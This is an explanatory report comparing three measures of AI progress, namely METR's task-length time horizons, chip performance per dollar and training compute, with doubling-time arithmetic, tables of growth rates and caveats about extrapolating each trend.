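# Which measure of AI progress to track: task length, hardware performance or training compute, and what each implies for forecasts

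## Three measures of progress and what a doubling time says

AI progress has no agreed unit. People who track or forecast it mostly use one of three measures: the performance of the chips that AI runs on, the amount of computation used to train the largest models, or the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. All three have grown roughly exponentially for years, so people usually describe each by its doubling time, which is how long it takes to become twice as large.

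The three measures have very different doubling times. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, the chip performance that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, while the computation used to train leading language models doubles every 5.2 months. Task length has doubled even faster, every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. If these trends continued for four years, chip performance per dollar would grow about fivefold and task length about ten-thousandfold.

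### What each measure counts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training or running a neural network consists almost entirely of these steps, so the number of FLOP measures the work done. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data center. OpenAI took two weeks to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus, a supercomputer built by xAI, could do the same job in under two hours. The job takes the same number of FLOP on either system, but Colossus performs more than 150 times as many per second.

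Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Inference compute is the compute used to run the trained model, and it grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

Hardware performance can mean raw speed or speed per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 chip is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100, released in 2016, at about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, so Epoch AI estimates that it delivers about 37 times as much speed per dollar. Forecasters mostly want this second measure, expressed in FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, divides a chip's theoretical peak speed by its purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI's dashboard instead averages over the chips bought each quarter. It also tracks the combined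 computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, which doubles every nine months because buyers are spending more as well as getting better chips.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task-length measure as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", the time people typically take on the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, gives agents the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where that curve crosses 50%. The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

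A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do a day's work in any job, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, who lacks the background knowledge of someone who works on it daily.

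Chip performance and training compute are inputs that developers buy, while the time horizon is an outcome. Models may not improve as inputs grow if a developer wastes them, and the time horizon can lengthen without more inputs if somebody finds a better training method or gives the model better tools. An analyst can check inputs against budgets and chip shipments, but they don't measure what the spending achieves. Time horizons measure the outcome people care about, but they depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose.

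### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate g per year multiplies by e^(gT) over T years. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time, and the doubling time gives growth over any other period:

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

growth over T years = 2^(T / doubling time)

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, so g is ln 1.49, or about 0.40, and the doubling time is 1.7 years. Mistakenly using 0.49 for g would give 1.4 years. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so g is 1.61 and the doubling time is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

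METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 196 days for the trend since 2019 and 131 days for the trend since 2023. The table projects four years of growth from these two figures, the 3.6 months of November 2026 and Epoch AI's three figures, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Quantity | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
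|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 1.49× | about 5× |
| New chip capacity sold per quarter | Epoch AI | 9 months | 2.5× | 39× |
| Training compute, leading language models | Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 5× | 625× |
| Time horizon, trend since 2019 | METR | 196 days | 3.6× | 175× |
| Time horizon, trend since 2023 | METR | 131 days | 6.9× | 2,300× |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 10× | 10,000× |

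Ranking these rows as amounts of progress would be a mistake because they measure different things. One is a ratio of speed to price, another is a volume of sales, another is a count of operations, and the last three are lengths of time. Doubling compute does not double capability, and a doubling in one row cannot be converted into a doubling in another.

People do make the jump. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, set doubling times for several AI measures side by side, take the seven-month doubling of task length, and conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The multiplication is fine. What triples, though, is the length of the tasks, and nobody has defined a sense of "capable" in which finishing a three-hour task is three times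 as much as finishing a one-hour task. (They do add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.)

Multiplying task length by the same factor can add a little difficulty or a lot, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

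Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI also publishes a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024, so it has no constant doubling time. Over much the same period, the frontier looks exponential on another outcome measure, while training compute grows fivefold a year.

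### How the inputs fit together

Among the inputs there is an exact relation:

training compute = dollars spent on chip time × operations per dollar

The second factor is FLOP/s per dollar multiplied by the chip's working life in seconds. A hypothetical chip that costs $40,000, sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in training and lasts four years (about 126 million seconds) would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, or slightly more than 10^18 per dollar. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use the full lifetimes of 10,000 such chips, which would cost $400 million, excluding power and buildings. In practice, a developer would run far more than 10,000 chips for a few months each.

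The two factors multiply, so their yearly growth multiples do too. On its dashboard, Epoch AI reports training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it reports for training compute. This is a rough check, because the figures cover different years and a chip's price is only part of the cost of using it. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and chip performance per dollar for the rest. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

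The table's 625-fold rise in training compute assumes that spending per run grows 150-fold in four years (3.5 to the fourth power), which would turn a $400 million run into a $60 billion one. If budgets stopped growing now and nothing else changed, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and the rise would be 5-fold. Anyone who extends the training compute trend is therefore also forecasting how much investors will spend.

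No such identity links compute to the time horizon, so researchers have to propose a relationship and test it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) observes that the time horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's R&D compute (what it uses for experiments and training, not for serving customers) have both grown at constant rates, and builds a model in which the growth of one is proportional to the growth of the other. If that is right, slower compute growth means slower growth in task length. But many other explanations would also fit two quantities that grew steadily over the same years.

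### What to settle before extending a line

The choice of measure depends first on what is being forecast. A forecast of what a given amount of computation will cost to run in 2030 depends on chip prices, and a time horizon doesn't help with it. Whether an agent will be able to carry out a month-long software project is a question about outcomes, and predicting that from chip prices requires a long chain of further assumptions.

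Compounding turns a modest uncertainty in the growth rate into a large uncertainty in the forecast. METR's estimate of 131 days for the doubling time of task length has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which over four years means growth of between about 13,000 and 540 times. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 alone is 89 days, which would give growth of nearly 90,000 times. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is narrower, at four to six times a year, but over four years it still gives a range of 256 to about 1,300 times.

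A large error in the level of the time horizon can shift forecast dates by only a few months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals just over four months of progress. If the estimated doubling time is 10% too short, the forecast is off by about as much after four years, and the error keeps growing.

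Growth rates also change. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. Three more years at the 2023 rate would have multiplied it by 216, compared with about 16 at the later rate. A forecaster therefore needs to consider what drives a trend and how long that driver can last. One driver of training compute is the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, and growth over four years would fall from 625-fold to about 160-fold. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips at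 once, but growth would then depend on their budgets.

Time horizons can also become hard to measure while they are still growing, because measuring them requires tasks of the right length and people to time on them. FLOP can be counted at any scale. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Growth of 175 times would take that to a little under half a working year, and growth of 10,000 times to about 27 working years. METR's revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Long before its end, a four-year extrapolation therefore predicts horizons that can't yet be checked against reliable measurements.

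## Hardware performance, price and installed capacity

"Hardware progress" can mean faster chips, more speed per dollar, more computing power sold each quarter, or a larger total stock of computing power. Doubling times range from 2.3 years for the speed of a single chip to under eight months for the total stock. Dividing a chip's speed by its price gives speed per dollar. Multiplying that by quarterly spending gives the computing power sold that quarter, and quarterly sales add up to the total stock.

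### The speed of one chip

The peak speed of AI chips rose 36% a year between about 2010 and 2023, doubling every 2.3 years, as Rahman (2024) reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Peak speed is the theoretical maximum on a chip's specification sheet. Rahman's figures are for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and the trend for 32-bit numbers was similar.

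Hardware performance is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. Increases in transistor count used to translate fairly directly into speed, but Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, describe how that link weakened. Until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area rather than its number of transistors, so manufacturers could add transistors without using more power. After that, heat kept them from raising clock speeds, so they added processing cores instead, which helps mainly with work that splits into parallel parts. Coyle and Hampton found that the performance of ordinary processors had risen about 100-fold since 2000, whereas doubling every two years would have given nearly 3,000-fold by 2023. AI chips came closer to Moore's law, partly because the computations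 in neural networks split into parallel parts very well.

A chip's performance depends on the number format it uses. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or even 4. Fewer bits mean less precision, but the number takes up less memory and the arithmetic needs less circuitry, so the chip can do more operations per second. The electronics vendor ALLPCB says 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying matrices) is roughly 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI notes in its hardware database that AI developers have moved to lower precision over time.

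Rahman's doubling time of 2.3 years excludes such jumps because it holds the number format fixed. Ten years of growth at that rate makes a chip about 20 times as fast. If developers also gain a factor of 10 over the same period by switching formats and circuits, the chip does about 200 times as many operations per second, and the doubling time falls to 1.3 years. Both figures are correct, but only the 2.3-year trend could continue at the same pace, because formats are already down to 4 bits and few halvings are left.

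Claims about Nvidia's chips vary for similar reasons. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of a 25-fold improvement every five years, a doubling time of about 1.1 years. Epoch AI called that rate strongly overstated after studying 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, whose 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. The roughly 200-fold gain from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025 implies a doubling every 1.2 years, close to Huang's figure, but some of that gain came from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, and some from buying a more expensive chip.

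### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of performance per dollar deals with number formats by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, scores 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second either way. Halving the precision raises the score only if speed more than doubles. Epoch AI then adds up the scores of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid:

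performance per dollar = Σ (bit-operations per second × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Average performance per dollar, weighted by spending and measured in constant 2025 dollars, rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. An exponential fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to doubling times between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

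Multiplying by bit width only partly removes the format problem. In Epoch AI's sales data, which count 8-bit operations, Nvidia's B200 and B300 (the chips inside its GB200 and GB300 systems) each equal about 2.5 of the older H100s. The same data price them at $37,000 and $43,000, so the B300 delivers about 14% less 8-bit speed per dollar than the B200. On the bit-weighted score, it delivers about 32% more per dollar. The gain probably comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't help developers who can't use 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* lists the GB300 as 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic on paper.

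Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for nearly 80% of spending by the last quarter of 2025. The trend therefore depends heavily on the period fitted. In the table, the 83% comes from fitting the same kind of curve to Epoch AI's quarterly figures from the start of 2024, and the other rates are Epoch AI's own.

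| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | about 12 years | 1.3× |
| Early 2023 to end of 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | 4.9× |
| Early 2024 to end of 2025 | 83% | 14 months | 11× |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | about 100% | about 1 year | 16× |

A forecast based on data from 2024 onward includes all of the jump to Blackwell but little of the flat period before it. Starting in 2023 covers more of the cycle, but those 12 quarters still contain only one such jump. The average had almost stopped rising again by the end of 2025, gaining less than 3% in the last quarter. The next jump presumably depends on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

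Longer records only partly settle which rate to use. In its study of 470 graphics chips, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years and judged a doubling time below two years implausible. That study measured 32-bit speed and weighted every model equally, regardless of sales. The doubling time was 2.07 years for chips that AI researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for the chips with the best performance per dollar at any given time. The later figure of 1.7 years is therefore weak evidence that progress has accelerated. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 over nine years also implies a doubling time of 1.7 years, but two chips are a very small sample.

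Chip prices are not directly comparable across companies. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because of that margin. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, average performance per dollar would rise even if neither company improved its chips.

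### Capacity sold and capacity installed

New capacity is the computing power of the chips sold in a given quarter, and installed capacity is that of all chips sold so far, minus those their owners have retired. Chipmakers publish neither figure directly. Epoch AI estimates shipments by Nvidia, by far the largest seller, from the company's reported revenue and estimated chip prices. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Estimates for some other companies, especially Huawei, are much rougher.

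Yearly growth in the computing power sold slowed from sixfold to about 2.5-fold after 2023, and its main source shifted from higher spending to better performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's price data, spending on AI chips was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024 while performance per dollar improved by 23%, but in 2025 spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%. A forecast that the computing power sold will keep growing 2.5-fold a year therefore depends on either another large improvement in chips or a return to faster growth in spending.

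Some evidence points to a further slowdown within the period since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't consider it statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could explain it. Shipments can also change a lot from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled from Broadcom's second quarter of 2026 to its third, because it shipped about 65% more chips and the average chip was more powerful.

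The stock of installed computing power has been growing faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity as in 2024. If the stock was 100 at the end of 2024, it was 300 a year later, so buyers added 200 in 2025, two thirds of the new total. If sales then grow 2.5 times a year, buyers add 500 in 2026 and 1,250 in 2027, and the stock reaches 800 and then 2,050. Its yearly growth falls from 3-fold to 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of sales. Because growth in the stock lags behind growth in sales, a forecaster who extends the 2025 tripling is partly projecting the 2023 surge in sales forward.

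In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales rather than to installed capacity. The estimate differs from the later 2.5-fold figure mainly because the earlier fit starts sooner and so includes the surge of 2023.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit speed. That figure counts chips sold, some of which may not yet be installed in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. A leading developer can therefore increase its share of the stock and, for a while, train larger models than global growth alone would allow.

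### Capacity for running agents

A chip's peak computing speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents it can serve. To produce each new token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read the model's parameters and a record of the preceding text from memory. For an agent on a long task, that record can be very large, and waiting for memory or for data from other chips can take longer than the arithmetic. ALLPCB reports that the rate at which chips can read from memory doubled every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years.

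In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of one GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with chip sales, in effect counting each chip by how much agent work it can do. Capacity measured this way grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed. Each unit of 8-bit speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

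SemiAnalysis measured a similar effect by running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on racks of GB200 and GB300 chips. Based on the specifications, the GB300 should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the GB200. In the most favorable setting it did 2.31 times as much, because its larger memory allowed a more efficient way of spreading the model across the rack. Such a jump can happen suddenly when memory becomes large enough for a given model, so one year of 4.6-fold growth is weak evidence that another will follow.

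Inference capacity also depends on how fast users want their answers. Nexithon Technologies cites results for a Rubin system that produced about 48,900 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once, or about 32 per user. With five requests at once, the same class of system produced about 800 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Any single figure for inference capacity therefore reflects some balance between total output and speed for each user.

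With such an assumption, researchers can use hardware data to estimate how much AI work the world could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many GB300 equivalents manufacturers could build from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. They concluded that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Chip counts are well suited to such estimates, which economists need when they model AI as extra labor. Most of the range comes from the choice of model, though, and chip data don't show which jobs either kind of agent could do.

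The price of a result from an AI model depends on how much computation the model needs as well as on the price of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, partly because models need less computation for the same result. Prices for the most capable models could still rise if demand outgrows supply, which Epoch AI considers likely soon, especially for agents that work with long texts.

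Capability can also jump while the world's stock of chips barely changes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, the record on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 169 to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that one-day rise equals about four months of progress.

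## Compute used in the largest training runs

The world's stock of chips limits how large a training run anyone could attempt, but it doesn't show how much compute went into any particular model. Developers rarely publish that figure for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Two ways to count the work

One method starts from the model. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that a model learns) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, which makes two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add these up to six:

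training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. It had 213 million parameters, but about 62 million of them were in lookup tables that turn words into numbers without arithmetic. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the other 151 million took 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, calculates 7.0 × 10^18 by going through the same model layer by layer.

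Many newer large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters belong in the shortcut. The shortcut also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which is small for short texts but grows with their length.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach, typically 30% to 50% in large runs because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That comes to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, and 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 across the 30% to 50% range. Epoch AI's published figure of 5 × 10^26 would require 57%. The gap could come from faster 8-bit arithmetic or from an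 error in the chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

When it can, Epoch AI counts a training run's operations rather than estimating compute from hardware and training time, because counting avoids guessing the utilization. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Because these estimates are derived from benchmark scores, Epoch AI advises against using them to test whether compute predicts those scores.

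Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, its "likely" estimates by a factor of 10, and its "speculative" estimates, which include the one for GPT-4, by a factor of 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 equals more than two years. The slope of a trend fitted to many models is more reliable than any single estimate, provided the errors don't drift in one direction over time.

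### The slope depends on the models

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, quotes the estimate but did not verify it. Growth has since slowed from that rate, which is about 11-fold a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If compute had kept growing 11-fold a year, the largest run would have reached 7 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, but Grok 4 used less than 1% of that.

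Epoch AI's current fivefold rate is for language models released from 2020 onward that were among the five largest at their release. Choosing different models or a different period gives different rates. The table rows below OpenAI's estimate come from an Epoch AI analysis with data up to May 2024. "Notable" models were heavily cited or used, set a benchmark record, or mattered historically.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
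|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, OpenAI's estimate | 2012–2018 | 11× | 3.4 months | 16,000× |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 280× |
| Ten largest to date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 790× |
| Ten largest to date, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 310× |
| Ten largest to date, with AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 120× |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 8,100× |
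| Ten largest language models to date | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | 625× |
| OpenAI's largest models | 2017–2024 | 5× | 5.2 months | 625× |
| Meta's largest models | 2015–2024 | 7× | 4.3 months | 2,400× |

The 9.5-fold growth rate for language models mostly reflects their catching up with the largest AI systems of the time. They started out much smaller, drew level around 2020, and then slowed to the general pace. A forecast that extends the 9.5-fold rate would assume a second catch-up, but language models no longer have larger systems to catch up with.

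Including two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lowers the estimated growth in training compute since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Both versions used most of their compute to simulate games, and they were so large for their time that they make growth look faster before them and slower after. Growth rates for single companies are even less certain, with an interval of 3-fold to 10-fold a year for OpenAI.

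In data up to mid-2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest, and a forecaster at the time could have used either rate. Starting from GPT-3, the lower rate gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of December 2023, and the higher rate gives 2.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that month, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

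It isn't clear why growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the available hardware, so they could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

### The largest known run

Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, more than a year after its release. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the record at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The hardware for such a run exists. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

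Someone could have trained such a model, but that doesn't mean anyone did. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI acknowledged having limited data on closed models after early 2025. Even for models above 10^25 FLOP, it had to infer several training compute figures from benchmark scores because the developers had disclosed too little. The chart in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* now uses color to distinguish figures reported by developers from Epoch AI's estimates. The fivefold trend is therefore much better supported for 2020 to early 2025 than for the period since.

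### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. If run length grows about 1.4-fold a year and each chip gets 36% faster, the long-run rate for a fixed number format, then fivefold growth requires about 2.6 times as many chips each year:

1.4 × 1.36 × 2.6 ≈ 5

On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for about 60% of the growth, and longer runs and faster chips for about 20% each. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, but its own 1.4-fold rate for run length is too low to support that share for the years since 2020.

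Runs can't keep getting longer, because a run that starts early is stuck with old methods and, for the most part, old chips. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to decide when to start. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold. Then g is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who trained for longer would lose to a rival who started later. The answer depends heavily on algorithms: if they improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about 12 months.

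If Epoch AI's trend continues, runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year after that, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run about 3.7-fold a year rather than 2.6-fold, by building clusters faster or spreading one run across several sites.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer, though for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, mentions reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. If so, developers could still get a one-time increase in compute by lengthening them. Going from two months to 8.6 would multiply training compute by 4.3, equivalent to about 11 months of growth at fivefold a year.

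### A better model with less compute

Until GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models took about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out only months earlier, but still performed better at coding, search and many other useful tasks.

The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. In post-training, the developer refines the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Until 2024, pretraining used about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive.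 In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and spare compute for the necessary experiments, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers waiting. A shortage of chips also ruled out another hundredfold jump in training compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a 10^27 FLOP run needs at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

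Post-training compute could grow so quickly only because it started so small. By one estimate, developers increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months and to ten times pretraining compute in a year. Tripling it at that point would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

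GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute. At the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs, compute would have increased 56-fold over that period. Training compute for the best models therefore grew at most about 1.6-fold a year. Forecasting capabilities from the fivefold trend assumes that the largest models are also the best, which was not true for much of 2023 to 2025.

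### What the count leaves out

Compute used for reinforcement learning belongs in the total, but it's hard to count. xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at problems, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. A dollar or a chip-hour therefore yields fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. As developers shift money to reinforcement learning, FLOP can grow more slowly than spending even if nobody is cutting back.

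The compute used in the largest training runs excludes experiments, which cost far more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare the cost of their final runs with their total spending on R&D compute. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10%, or $500 million out of $5 billion. The error bars are wide, and the MiniMax figure falls to 12% without its video models, but final runs made up less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies, which differ enormously in size.

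The final training run shrank with GPT-5, but OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who tracked only training runs would have seen a decline and missed this growth.

A model can also benefit from the compute used to train another model. Developers often train on synthetic data generated by a larger model, or on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax's total doesn't include the compute used to train Claude, although MiniMax presumably benefited from it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it's unclear whether the larger model's training compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

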